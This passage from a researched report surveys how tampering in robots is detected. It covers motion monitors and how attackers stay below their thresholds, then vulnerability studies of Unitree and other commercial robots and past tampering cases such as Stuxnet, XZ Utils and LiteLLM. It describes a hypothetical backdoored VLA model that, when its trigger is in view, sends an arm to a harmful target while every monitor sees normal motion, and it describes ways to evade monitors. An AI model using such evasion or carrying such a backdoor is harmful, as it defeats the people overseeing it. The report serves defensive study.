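PID-Piper replaces the equations with a neural network trained to predict the output of the vehicle's ordinary controller. When the two outputs differ by too much for too long, the network takes over the steering. Its developers tested it on three real and three simulated vehicles. In simulated missions under obvious attacks, PID-Piper brought the vehicle to within ten metres of its destination in 25 of 30 cases, with no crashes. The older monitors also detected all these attacks, but Control Invariants and SAVIOR, which the researchers had adapted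 to take over the steering, did not complete any mission successfully.

The same researchers compared how far an attacker could push a simulated drone off course by staying just below each monitor's threshold.

| Monitor | False alarms in 30 normal missions | Deviation without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Control Invariants | 7 | Over 160 metres on a 5-kilometre flight |
| SAVIOR | 4 | About 70 metres at any distance |
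| PID-Piper | 3 | Under 10 metres on a 5-kilometre flight |

The PID-Piper researchers reported a false positive rate of zero because they counted a false alarm only if the mission then failed. By the usual definition, PID-Piper raised false alarms in 10% of normal missions. Missions lasted about three minutes, so this is about one false alarm per half hour of flight. Control Invariants had no false alarms in its own developers' tests but seven in the PID-Piper tests, so the choice of missions and settings affects the results. PID-Piper's developers also ran the comparison in which it performed best.

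*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, a 2022 successor to PID-Piper, deals with attacks on several sensors at once.

### Wind and changing loads

A gust pushes a drone in a way that doesn't match its motor commands, just as an attack might. In simulation, a sudden increase in wind caused SAVIOR to raise false alarms. Adding readings from a wind sensor to its model helped avoid them, but the owner then has to trust another sensor. The real test flights took place without significant wind.

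PID-Piper's network predicted the drone's tilt almost as well in winds of 15 to 35 kilometres an hour as in normal conditions, with an average error of at most 1.38 degrees compared with 1.11. This is encouraging, but prediction error doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms. Control Invariants tolerated winds of up to 25 metres a second in a sharp turn, and its error rose substantially only at 30. Its loose threshold helps it tolerate strong winds, but also lets an attacker disturb the drone's motion more without being detected.

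A heavy parcel has a similar effect on an arm. If the arm holds a 5-kilogram parcel 0.8 metres from its shoulder joint, gravity adds about 39 newton metres of torque. A monitor whose model omits the parcel would treat this as foreign torque. The Control Invariants paper suggests preparing a separate model for each load. The warehouse would then have to supply the parcel's weight, and a falsified weight could keep the monitor from detecting a false torque.

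### What newer work adds

Slow drift is still hard for these monitors to detect. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual-based monitors respond well to sudden jumps but can raise no alarm for a long time while a reading drifts. In a simulation described in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attacker pushed an electric car about 1.3 metres off course during a lane change while triggering few alarms.

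*Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a drone monitor that allows for attacks its detector misses. The monitor calculates how far an attack could shift the drone's position readings without triggering the detector, then uses this to set an upper limit on the probability that the drone is in a forbidden area. For example, if an undetected attack could shift the reported position by 0.3 metres, a drone that appears to be 0.2 metres outside a no-fly zone might already be inside it. The researchers flew a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, in an arena with marked no-fly zones. In separate controlled comparisons, the monitor underestimated the risk less often than two Kalman filters that reject or limit suspicious readings.

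Because an alarm may be false, deciding how to respond to it is a separate problem. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a method that estimates how much to trust each alarm and actively gathers more evidence before responding. The paper leaves tests on real drones and ground vehicles for future work.

### Monitors outside the robot

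SAVIOR and PID-Piper run as part of the vehicle's autopilot software, so they work best against outsiders who deceive the sensors. An intruder who controls the autopilot could feed them false data or ignore their alarms. According to the SAVIOR paper, guarding against this would require the monitor to read the sensors directly and be the only program allowed to command the motors. Janus comes closer to this, but it still relies on the same chip as the controller. A separate computer with its own sensors doesn't depend on the robot's chip.

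A team at Ohio State University worked on such a system for factories. According to TEES, the engineering research agency of the Texas A&M University System, the team used low-cost cameras to check whether robots were behaving correctly. It also studied whether operators' biosignals (measurements of their bodies' reactions) could reveal that a robot had become untrustworthy, and considered replay attacks on the line between a computer and a robot. The TEES account supports the idea of an outside monitor, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how well the system worked.

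Monitors can also check a robot's movements against its power use. A meter on the supply cable measures the energy the motors draw, whatever the robot's software reports. Lifting an extra 5 kilograms at half a metre a second takes at least about 25 more watts. Longari and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Pu and colleagues that trained a neural network on the relationship between an industrial arm's movements and its power consumption. It worked whatever the arm's task, but its developers tested it only on large anomalies, and its alarms gave little explanation of what had gone wrong. A power meter also can't easily distinguish a movement to the left from the same movement to the right.

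A monitor could use sound and radio emissions in the same way. A motor's pitch changes with its speed, and its electronics emit radio noise as they switch current on and off. The monitor could pick up these signals with a microphone or radio receiver and compare them with recordings from normal operation. Other machines in a busy warehouse would make both signals harder to interpret.

An independent monitor needs more than its own sensors. Someone has to install and calibrate them, keep any camera's view clear and protect the monitor's computer from intruders. The monitor also needs a record of the intended movement from a source other than the robot, because a compromised robot could report whatever it was doing as intended. To prevent harm, the monitor needs its own means of stopping the robot, such as a switch on the motors' power supply. Cutting the power could itself be dangerous if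 a drone falls or an arm drops its load.

### A smooth delivery to the wrong place

Suppose a worker tells a warehouse arm to put a bottle of cleaning fluid in a bin for chemicals. The arm runs a backdoored VLA model, and the trigger is in view. The model sends the arm to a food crate half a metre to the left instead. The arm lifts the bottle at its usual speed, turns smoothly and sets it down without a bump.

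Janus would raise no alarm, because it compares the motors' work with the planned movement, and here the motors carry out the plan exactly. Longari and colleagues exclude malicious changes to the robot's task and assume that the high-level controller always supplies correct targets. Equations like SAVIOR's would predict where these motor commands should take the arm, and the arm would go there. A network like PID-Piper's would predict how the controller should pursue the target it receives, even though that target is wrong. The power draw would look normal too, because the arm lifts the same bottle to a similar height. A camera would record the bottle in the food crate, but the footage alone wouldn't show that the bottle belonged in the other bin.

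All these monitors check whether the robot moves as commanded, so none of them can detect a harmful command that produces normal motion. More accurate sensors wouldn't help. In *SSD* (2025), a backdoored drone navigation system mostly stayed below motion monitors' thresholds.

A monitor has to compare a robot's movement with its purpose to catch the wrong delivery. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) uses a neural network trained on normal behaviour to score how unlikely each robot's action is in its current situation. Driving to the loading dock might then score as normal for a robot carrying an outgoing parcel but suspicious for an empty one. This method could still miss the bottle in the food crate if the arm often fills both containers and the monitor has no record of the order.

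A precisely stated mission is easier to check. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev, 2026) considers a robot that patrols an area. Uncertainty about each part of the area grows until the robot returns to it. The method calculates in advance which combinations of position, command and uncertainty still allow the robot to keep every part's uncertainty within its limit. While the robot works, the monitor checks that it stays within this set of combinations. A robot that drives perfectly but neglects one corner will eventually leave the set, whatever its control software is doing. Nenchev demonstrated the monitor on a real four-wheeled robot in a labyrinth.

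The warehouse could apply the same idea more simply with a scanner above each bin that compares the bottle's label with the original order, which the scanner would get from the stock system instead of the robot. This would catch a mistake only on delivery, which is soon enough for a misplaced bottle but too late if the robot hits someone. A household robot that accepts any spoken request is harder to check because nobody has written down every acceptable result. For such a robot, a monitor that reads the control model's internal activity may provide evidence that the robot's motion can't.

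### Sensors, clocks and motion models

Each design shifts trust to different parts of the system.

| Monitor | Sensors | Clock | Motion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | Trusts the arm's position and current sensors | Protected timer in the controller's chip | Mass and shape of the arm; the alarm threshold has to allow for friction |
| Control Invariants, SAVIOR and PID-Piper | Can detect a false reading if it conflicts with the model | The autopilot's own timing | Fitted to test missions |
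| Outside camera | Trusts the camera | The monitor's own clock | Expected path of the robot |
| Power meter | Trusts the meter | Must match power readings to movements | Normal power use for each movement |

Janus makes the strongest assumption about sensors. If someone replaced a joint's position sensor with one that gave false readings, those readings would enter the secure part of the chip like any others. An outside camera with a view of the joint could expose the replacement.

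A clock error can make a robot's measured speed wrong. If a robot covers two metres in one second but its clock counts 1.25 seconds, its speed appears to be 1.6 metres a second instead of two. A monitor with its own clock could catch this. *Stability-Drift Early Warning* treats the analysis of timing faults as a separate line of research from the detection of false sensor readings, so a monitor that does well in tests of one may not have been tested on the other.

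The motion model has to be accurate in the conditions where the robot works. The Control Invariants paper reports substantial prediction errors when one vehicle's model was used on another, even when both ran the same control software. An owner therefore has to refit a monitor before using it on a different type of robot. Differences between two robots of the same type are presumably smaller, but they still limit how low a shared threshold can be.

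### From minutes of testing to years of use

Short tests can measure fairly well how quickly a monitor responds, because a sudden false reading affects a motor within a fraction of a second and engineers can repeat the experiment many times. They are much less useful for estimating how many kinds of attack a monitor would catch. Control Invariants and PID-Piper imitated physical attacks by altering the vehicles' software, because the researchers lacked equipment such as noise emitters. The detection rates they report apply only to the attacks the researchers chose to test.

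Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more hours of testing. A monitor with no false alarms in 20 missions could still have a true rate of almost 14% per mission, at the 95% confidence level. As with TrojAI's clean models, showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a false alarm, where each trial is one hour of operation. One robot running day and night would take 125 days to complete them. A fleet of 30 would take 100 hours, but such a short test would reveal little about the effects of ageing.

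Over years of use, gears wear, batteries weaken and repair shops replace motors. Longari and colleagues warn that even slight wear could raise the residual enough to cause false alarms if the threshold is too low. The owner could raise the threshold, but an attacker could then alter the robot's motion more without triggering an alarm. The owner could instead refit the model to the robot's current behaviour, but the new model could then include the effects of gradual tampering as normal behaviour.

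Repeating a fixed test movement with a known weight every month would help with this. The owner could compare each result with the first one, recorded on delivery, instead of with last month's. An outside camera or power meter should make the measurements, because a corrupted controller could detect the test and move the arm normally until it ended. A growing difference would show that the arm had changed, and a mechanic would then have to find out whether the cause was a worn gear or an altered part.

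## Security examinations of commercial robots

In most of the tests described so far, researchers planted the corruption they were trying to detect. Other researchers have bought commercial robots and taken them apart without knowing what they would find. They were looking for weaknesses an attacker could use, not for signs of tampering. Most of what they found looks like careless engineering, but in one robot the maker had installed an undocumented remote-access service.

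Several teams have examined robots from Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China. It makes four-legged robots, including the Go1, Go2 and B2, and humanoids, including the G1 and H1.

### The remote-access service in the Go1

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, two security researchers who owned Go1 robots, found the service by studying the robot's firmware and the software running on it. According to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*, the service came with every version of the robot, from the $2,500 model to the $8,500 one for research institutions. It connected the robot to CloudSail, a commercial product that lets engineers reach equipment behind a firewall.

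Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that outsiders could see where Go1 robots were and, if a robot was online, watch its cameras without logging in. They could also take full control if the owner had kept the default password. Makris and Finisterre confirmed this on each other's robots. The public advisory, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) from AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas, adds that an intruder needed a valid access key and could use the robot to reach other computers on the owner's network.

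Unitree received a first warning on Twitter in December 2023, but the access key still worked when the researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025. Unitree cancelled the key within about three days and says it shut down the whole service on 29 March. AHA! confirms that the known key no longer works, but advises owners to disable the program on the robot as well, because Unitree could issue another key. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that changing the default password helps little because some of the robot's own programs rely on it.

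Unitree denies that the service was a backdoor. In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company argues that a backdoor, unlike a vulnerability, is hidden and deliberate. It says that any owner could log in and see the program's files, and that the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers. It also says that the robot was offline unless the owner connected it, and that a service agreement on a Unitree website described the risks. Unitree blames the intrusion on hackers who illegally obtained the key from the company that ran the service.

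The visibility of the files is a weak defence, because owners could not tell from the program's name who could connect. AHA! found nothing about the service in the documentation supplied with the robot, and no way for owners to opt in or out. The Go1 therefore closely resembles the earlier example of a warehouse robot with an unlisted support channel. Of Zdziarski's three tests for a backdoor, the service meets access and probably lack of consent, but intent is disputed. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, called the service intentional. Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether Unitree had meant to spy on customers or had built the system badly.

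### What the G1 transmits

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined a G1 for Alias Robotics, the robot security company he founded. He took the robot apart, copied its files and recorded its network traffic. He withheld how he first gained access, but a shorter paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre describes a Bluetooth flaw that would have given him access.

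The researchers called the G1's security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far and graded it B+. Two layers of encryption protected the robot's settings. The outer layer used the same key in every G1, which the researchers recovered in less than 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depended on details of each robot's hardware and withstood more than 500 attempts to decrypt it. The researchers also found a private key, used to identify the robot to Unitree's servers, in a file that any program on the robot could read.

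Within five seconds of starting, the G1 opened lasting connections to two servers. To see what it was sending, the researchers captured ten minutes of data inside the robot, before the robot encrypted it. The messages contained battery voltages, joint positions, temperatures, processor load and a list of running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice, request for consent or opt-out.

The summary of *Cybersecurity AI* lists sound and images among the data the robot sent, but Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm this. The robot did record sound continuously and had software for streaming video to a cloud service, so it had the means to send both.

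The robot was not streaming video to the main server during the capture. It sent 187,378 bytes in ten minutes, or about 2.5 kilobits a second, and live video needs at least a hundred times that. The study also reports a speed of 1.03 megabits a second for this connection, but that would have added up to 77 megabytes over ten minutes, so the figure probably describes a brief burst. The robot could still have sent a text transcript of a conversation, or stored recordings to send later. One status report of about 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes accounts for less than a tenth of the data, and the published sample doesn't show what the rest was.

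Unitree replied that its robots work offline unless the user allows a connection. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The captured messages were much more detailed than this description suggests, though most of their contents could count as health status. Mayoral-Vilches places the servers in China. The robot's settings listed one server for China and another for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account but doesn't show where the second server is. Unitree promised better control over permissions. Capturing messages from a robot with later firmware would show whether the transmissions have changed.

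### UniPwn

A new owner uses Bluetooth to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, reported three weaknesses in this process, which they named UniPwn. All the robots used the same secret keys, the check on who was connecting was trivial, and the software could run text entered as a Wi-Fi setting as a command. Together, they gave anyone within Bluetooth range root access, or full administrative control of the computer. The weaknesses affected the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. These models run firmware from the same codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

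An intruder with root access could install a lasting backdoor. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris said an attacker could plant a program that steals data and blocks new firmware without the owner knowing. An infected robot could also attack other robots nearby. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July, the company told them that fixes could take "quarters or years", and soon afterwards it stopped replying. The researchers published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners soon.

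The best outside evidence of a fix is indirect. That October, another team installed a firmware version known to be vulnerable so it could use UniPwn to log in to a Go2. This suggests that newer versions had fixed the flaw, but also shows that someone with physical access to the robot could reintroduce it by installing old firmware.

### The Go2 and G1 flaws of 2026

That team consisted of Olivier Laflamme and a researcher called Ruikai, who bought the Go2 themselves. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws they found within a week of receiving it. The robot's internal messaging network accepted programs without checking who had sent them, and ran them with root access. When a newer firmware version blocked that route, the pair reached the same underlying code by altering data stored in the robot's phone app. In both demonstrations, they used an ordinary flaw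 to install a backdoor, a program that stayed on the robot and ran when triggered by certain button presses on the controller.

Unitree answered within a day, reproduced both flaws and opened a permanent channel for security reports. It released patches in February 2026, but Laflamme doesn't report testing them. He expects the flaw in the messaging network to remain in the EDU version, which Unitree sells to researchers and developers, because of what those customers need. The ability to run their own programs is a reason to buy that version, but the flaw also lets strangers on the network run programs on the robot.

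Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. One exploited the robot's chat program, which poorly checked the files sent to it. The other began over Bluetooth. By then each robot had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service gave any account holder a robot's key without checking that they owned the robot. The attacker could then gain root access by exploiting errors in the Wi-Fi software.

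An attacker with root access to a G1 could listen through its microphones, turn off its collision detection or put a backdoor in its image-recognition model, according to a write-up quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The attack could spread from one G1 to another, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him for the report. He says the change stops his Bluetooth demonstration as written, but an attacker who already has a robot's key could still use that route. A previous owner might have the key. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware on 1 September that should block the attack. Laflamme has not checked that firmware.

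### Robots from other makers

The same kinds of weakness appear across the industry. In 2017, IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from companies including SoftBank, Universal Robots, UBTECH and Rethink Robotics and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. In 2018, it infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with demonstration ransomware that also disabled the factory reset, the fix an owner would probably try first.

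In 2026, IOActive and Alias Robotics gave an AI agent a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, with the product names but no documentation. With human guidance, the agent found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. The lawnmower stored a password that was the same across the fleet and gave access to the maker's server, from which the agent could have commanded 267 robots. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from up to 70 metres away without a login.

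Makers responded poorly in both periods. In 2017, four of six replied, but two of those four never delivered the fixes they promised. In 2026, the exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, replied that it was not pursuing reports from outside researchers.

Several robot flaws were in the news again in early December 2026, some of them months after they were reported. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), dated 27 July, covers a four-legged robot used by armed forces. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without a password. A second person could join a session without the operator noticing, and an attacker on the network could lock the operator out. The Spanish researchers who found these flaws tested one version of the controller app. INCIBE listed no fix.

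Another flaw from earlier in the year affected Shark vacuums. The researcher tokay0 took one apart and extracted its certificate, the digital identity it presents to the maker's cloud service. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that the service let that one certificate send messages to any Shark device in the same cloud region. tokay0 gained remote control of a second vacuum he had bought. Depending on the model, an attacker could also obtain live video, a map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In one day he saw about 674,000 devices send a reply linked to the command feature, but this figure counts devices on the network, not hacked devices.

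He reported the flaw on 1 March and published it in July while it was still unpatched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. The maker, SharkNinja, fixed its cloud service on 20 July, and tokay0 lists the flaw as patched. IAPP's *Thought for the week* describes a programmer who wanted to drive his DJI vacuum with a game controller and accidentally found a similar flaw, through which he could reach roughly 7,000 machines.

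The Robotic Hacking Community launched a new database of security flaws on 2 December with help from the security firm VicOne, whose researchers also organise the group's hacking events, according to CTFtime. The database's first analysis used data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of 255 flaws specific to robots allowed an attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Manufacturers may have fixed some of the others quietly, as Unitree did with the Go1's access key.

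### Deliberate backdoor, undisclosed function or careless flaw

An examiner who finds a way into a robot usually learns what an intruder could do with it, but not why it exists. The table gives the best-supported interpretation of several findings and the evidence that could change it.

| Finding | Best-supported reading | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | Undisclosed function | Server records of staff secretly watching customers |
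| G1 data transmissions | Undisclosed function | A longer capture containing conversations, images or maps |
| UniPwn | Careless flaw | Internal messages telling engineers to leave it open |
| Go2 messaging network | Careless flaw; partly an intended feature in the EDU version | Design documents explaining who should have had access |
| Shark cloud permissions | Careless flaw | Records showing that staff chose the broad permissions for covert access |

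Ordinary carelessness explains UniPwn well. Shared keys and unfiltered input are old mistakes, and they give access to everyone nearby, including the maker's rivals. A maker that wanted secret access could reserve it for itself with a private key. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52325* (2025) records a similar mistake in ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums, which could run commands sent over Bluetooth without a login, and lists firmware versions that fix it. But a saboteur might choose a common mistake because it would look innocent, so the code alone can't show whether UniPwn was deliberate.

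An inspector should weigh a clue by how much more often it occurs with deliberate backdoors than with careless flaws. Suppose the inspector first assumes that one weakness in 20 is deliberate. If shared keys are one and a half times as common with deliberate backdoors as with careless flaws, finding one raises the probability only from 5% to about 7%. If records of staff secretly using the access are 200 times as common, finding them raises it to about 91%.

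The maker holds most of the strongest evidence of intent. The history of the source code would show who added a function and what reason they gave, and server records would show who connected to customers' robots. A regulator or court might be able to demand both, but a researcher who has only the robot can't. The maker's response is weaker evidence, because a company would want to close an exposed hole quickly whether it had left the hole through carelessness or on purpose. The researchers' public statements can't establish intent. IEEE Spectrum quotes Makris asking whether Unitree introduces such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and calling both answers "equally bad".

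The owner has to act on a security weakness whether it was accidental or deliberate, just as they would have to act on an accidental shortcut in a model. A deliberate weakness would also give the owner reason to doubt the maker's next update.

### What an owner could have checked

A Go1 owner could have logged in with the default password and found the remote-access program. The G1 was harder to check because its settings were encrypted and the researchers had to break in before they could study its software. IEEE Spectrum quotes Mayoral-Vilches as saying that an owner has to hack the robot to secure it properly. Fixing a flaw like UniPwn therefore also removes one way for honest inspectors to get access. A maker could avoid this problem by giving owners a supported way to read the firmware.

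Encrypting an update hides its contents but doesn't do the job of a signature. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a US government vulnerability record, states that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's updates and alter an update that the robot would then trust. This appeared to affect all the company's current robots in February 2026. The record adds that nobody had publicly described a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the firmware on the exoskeleton that IOActive examined. A checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one.

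Network traffic was easier to observe. An owner's router could have recorded when the G1 connected, to which addresses and how much it sent. That would have given the owner reason to question the transmissions, but encryption would have hidden their contents. The router also would not have recorded a UniPwn attack, because Bluetooth signals pass directly between the attacker and the robot.

The robot's own logs are the least reliable evidence because an intruder with root access can usually delete or rewrite them. An owner therefore needs copies sent to another machine before the attack, and even those would omit events that the robot never records. Mayoral-Vilches also found that the G1 lacked hardware security modules, protected chips that could have supported attestation.

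### A few robots, chosen by researchers

These examinations can't show which makers are safest. Researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. A robot that costs ten times as much may have as many flaws that nobody has looked for. Country of origin isn't a good guide either. The US restriction on foreign-made robots would not have prevented the Shark flaw based on origin alone, since SharkNinja is a Massachusetts company.

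The teams also overlap. Makris and Finisterre found the Go1 service and UniPwn and co-wrote the shorter G1 paper, and Alias Robotics took part in both the G1 study and IOActive's 2026 work. Alias, IOActive and VicOne all sell security services or products, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers. Outsiders can check many of the technical findings, and Unitree reproduced the Go2 flaws, but the warnings about espionage deserve more caution.

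Each result applies to particular firmware. The first Go2 demonstration stopped working on a version slightly newer than the one Laflamme started with, and he found another route the same day. A clean result can go out of date just as quickly. Laflamme did not have every model or version, and he lists several older ones that may also be vulnerable.

None of the teams reported testing a robot's trained models for backdoors. They studied the software, radio links and cloud services around the models, so a robot that passed all of these examinations could still have a backdoor in its models' weights.

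## Recorded tampering cases and how they were discovered

The flaws that researchers found in commercial robots show what an attacker could do, but the best-documented cases of actual tampering involve other equipment, such as industrial controllers, pagers and Linux computers. These cases affected layers that robots also have, and records usually show how long the tampering went unnoticed and what exposed it.

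### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious program that investigators believe damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It attacked programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that do much the same job as the low-level controller in a robot arm. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien explained in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that its final goal was to change the controllers' code and hide the changes from the operators. The operators saw normal readings while the machines malfunctioned, as in the replay attacks that physical watermarking is meant to expose.

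Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who didn't rely on those readings, saw the first sign of trouble. According to Datamation's *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet* (2011), they noticed in January 2010 that workers at the plant were replacing centrifuges at an extraordinary rate. They couldn't determine the cause from this, since centrifuges can also break because of bad parts or bad handling.

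Stuxnet was discovered on 17 June 2010, when Sergey Ulasen, who worked for a small antivirus company in Belarus, received a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting, according to the journalist Zetter (2011). The attackers had released Stuxnet in June 2009, so it had gone unrecognised for about a year.

Stuxnet might have stayed hidden longer if the attackers had been more patient. The 2009 version spread mainly on removable drives. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* attributes the discovery to the attackers' later use of a Windows flaw that let the program spread much more widely. Somebody had submitted an earlier version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than two and a half years before Ulasen's discovery, so having a copy to examine was not enough to expose the program.

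### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. A Reuters investigation, reported in The Times of Israel's *You want to ensure that if they look, they find something*, drew on photographs of a dismantled battery pack and a Lebanese source with first-hand knowledge. The battery contained plastic explosive and a detonator that X-rays could not reveal. ARY News adds that six grams of explosive lay between two ordinary lithium-ion cells, and that a strip of flammable material replaced the usual metal detonator.

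Hezbollah received the pagers in February and ran them through airport scanners, which showed nothing suspicious. *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies*, by the security specialist Schneier, quotes officials who said that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had supervised the pagers' assembly in Israel. The officials described the explosive as virtually undetectable even in a dismantled pager, and Israeli officials believed that Hezbollah had taken some apart. Unnamed officials are a weak source for how thorough those checks were, but the pagers stayed in use for about seven months, until the attackers set them off.

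Measuring the pager battery's capacity might have worked better than visual inspection. Six grams of lithium-ion cell normally store about 1.2 watt-hours, so a small battery containing six grams of explosive holds noticeably less energy than expected for its weight. The inspector would have needed an ordinary battery from another supplier for comparison, because a second pager from the same delivery would probably have had the same shortfall.

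### XZ Utils

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that two versions, released in late February and on 9 March 2024, contained malicious code. On some systems, the code attached itself to the program that handles remote logins and replaced one of the functions that check a user's key. This probably gave the attacker a way in without a valid login.

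Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, exposed the xz backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that remote logins on his test systems used too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors gave unexpected warnings. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version and 0.299 seconds without it. He recorded the processor's steps with the backdoor active and inactive, then looked for the point where the two recordings diverged.

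The attacker hid most of the code in compressed files disguised as test data in the project's public repository. The line that activated it was only in the release files that Linux distributors download, so a programmer who read the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and the delay disappeared when Freund first started the login program by hand.

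The memory warnings led to changes in the second release, which the project's developer presented as fixes. Freund thought this developer was probably involved in the attack. If so, the person best placed to explain the warnings had caused them. Similarly, a robot owner who reports a strange delay to the manufacturer could be reporting it to the person who caused it.

### LiteLLM and the March 2026 package attacks

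LiteLLM is a software library that lets programs use AI models from many providers. Attackers reached it through Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy's automated build system. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to put malicious code into 76 of the 77 labelled versions of a component that developers use to run Trivy automatically. Developers who ran an altered version could expose their passwords and keys to the attackers.

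On 24 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links these to the Trivy attack and to altered versions of another package, Telnyx, published three days later. The altered LiteLLM code collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and tried to install a lasting backdoor.

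A bug in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery. In one of the two versions, the malicious code ran every time a Python program started, including the one it had just launched, so copies multiplied until a computer at the company FutureSearch crashed. One of the company's engineers traced the cause with help from an AI coding agent. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also notes that LiteLLM's public code repository had no matching release.

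According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and public downloads ended at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. The altered versions had more than 119,000 downloads, which over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, while all versions of LiteLLM together normally have about 1,700 installations a minute.

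The security company VicOne suggests in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks* that the packages could have gone undetected far longer without the crash. That is plausible for LiteLLM, but nothing in PyPI's account of the Telnyx attack indicates that a crash was needed to detect it. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and reports from trusted users triggered an automatic block. It probably helped that security researchers were already looking for the group's work.

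### Malicious files on model repositories

Hugging Face is a large public website where developers share trained models. Some older file formats for model weights can also contain code that runs when someone loads the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on the site. One opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes another group of such files, known as nullifAI, which ReversingLabs found.

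In March 2026, a file disguised as the language model Qwen2 stayed on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. When Ali reported it in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, each of the site's scanners had either found no problem or not yet finished. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained no real weights. A working model of that kind takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so anyone who compared the file's size with the original's would have had reason to suspect it.

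Purpose-built detection tools have worked better here than in the other software cases. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a malicious upload found by automated scanning. The site had marked it as unsafe but still let people download it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) introduced a detector that monitors what a model file does when it runs, and its developers used it to find four more real examples.

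All these files contained ordinary malicious code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that scanners and safer file formats deal only with code that runs during loading. A VLA model with a learned backdoor in its weights would pass the same checks, because its file contains only numbers.

### The disputed radios in power inverters

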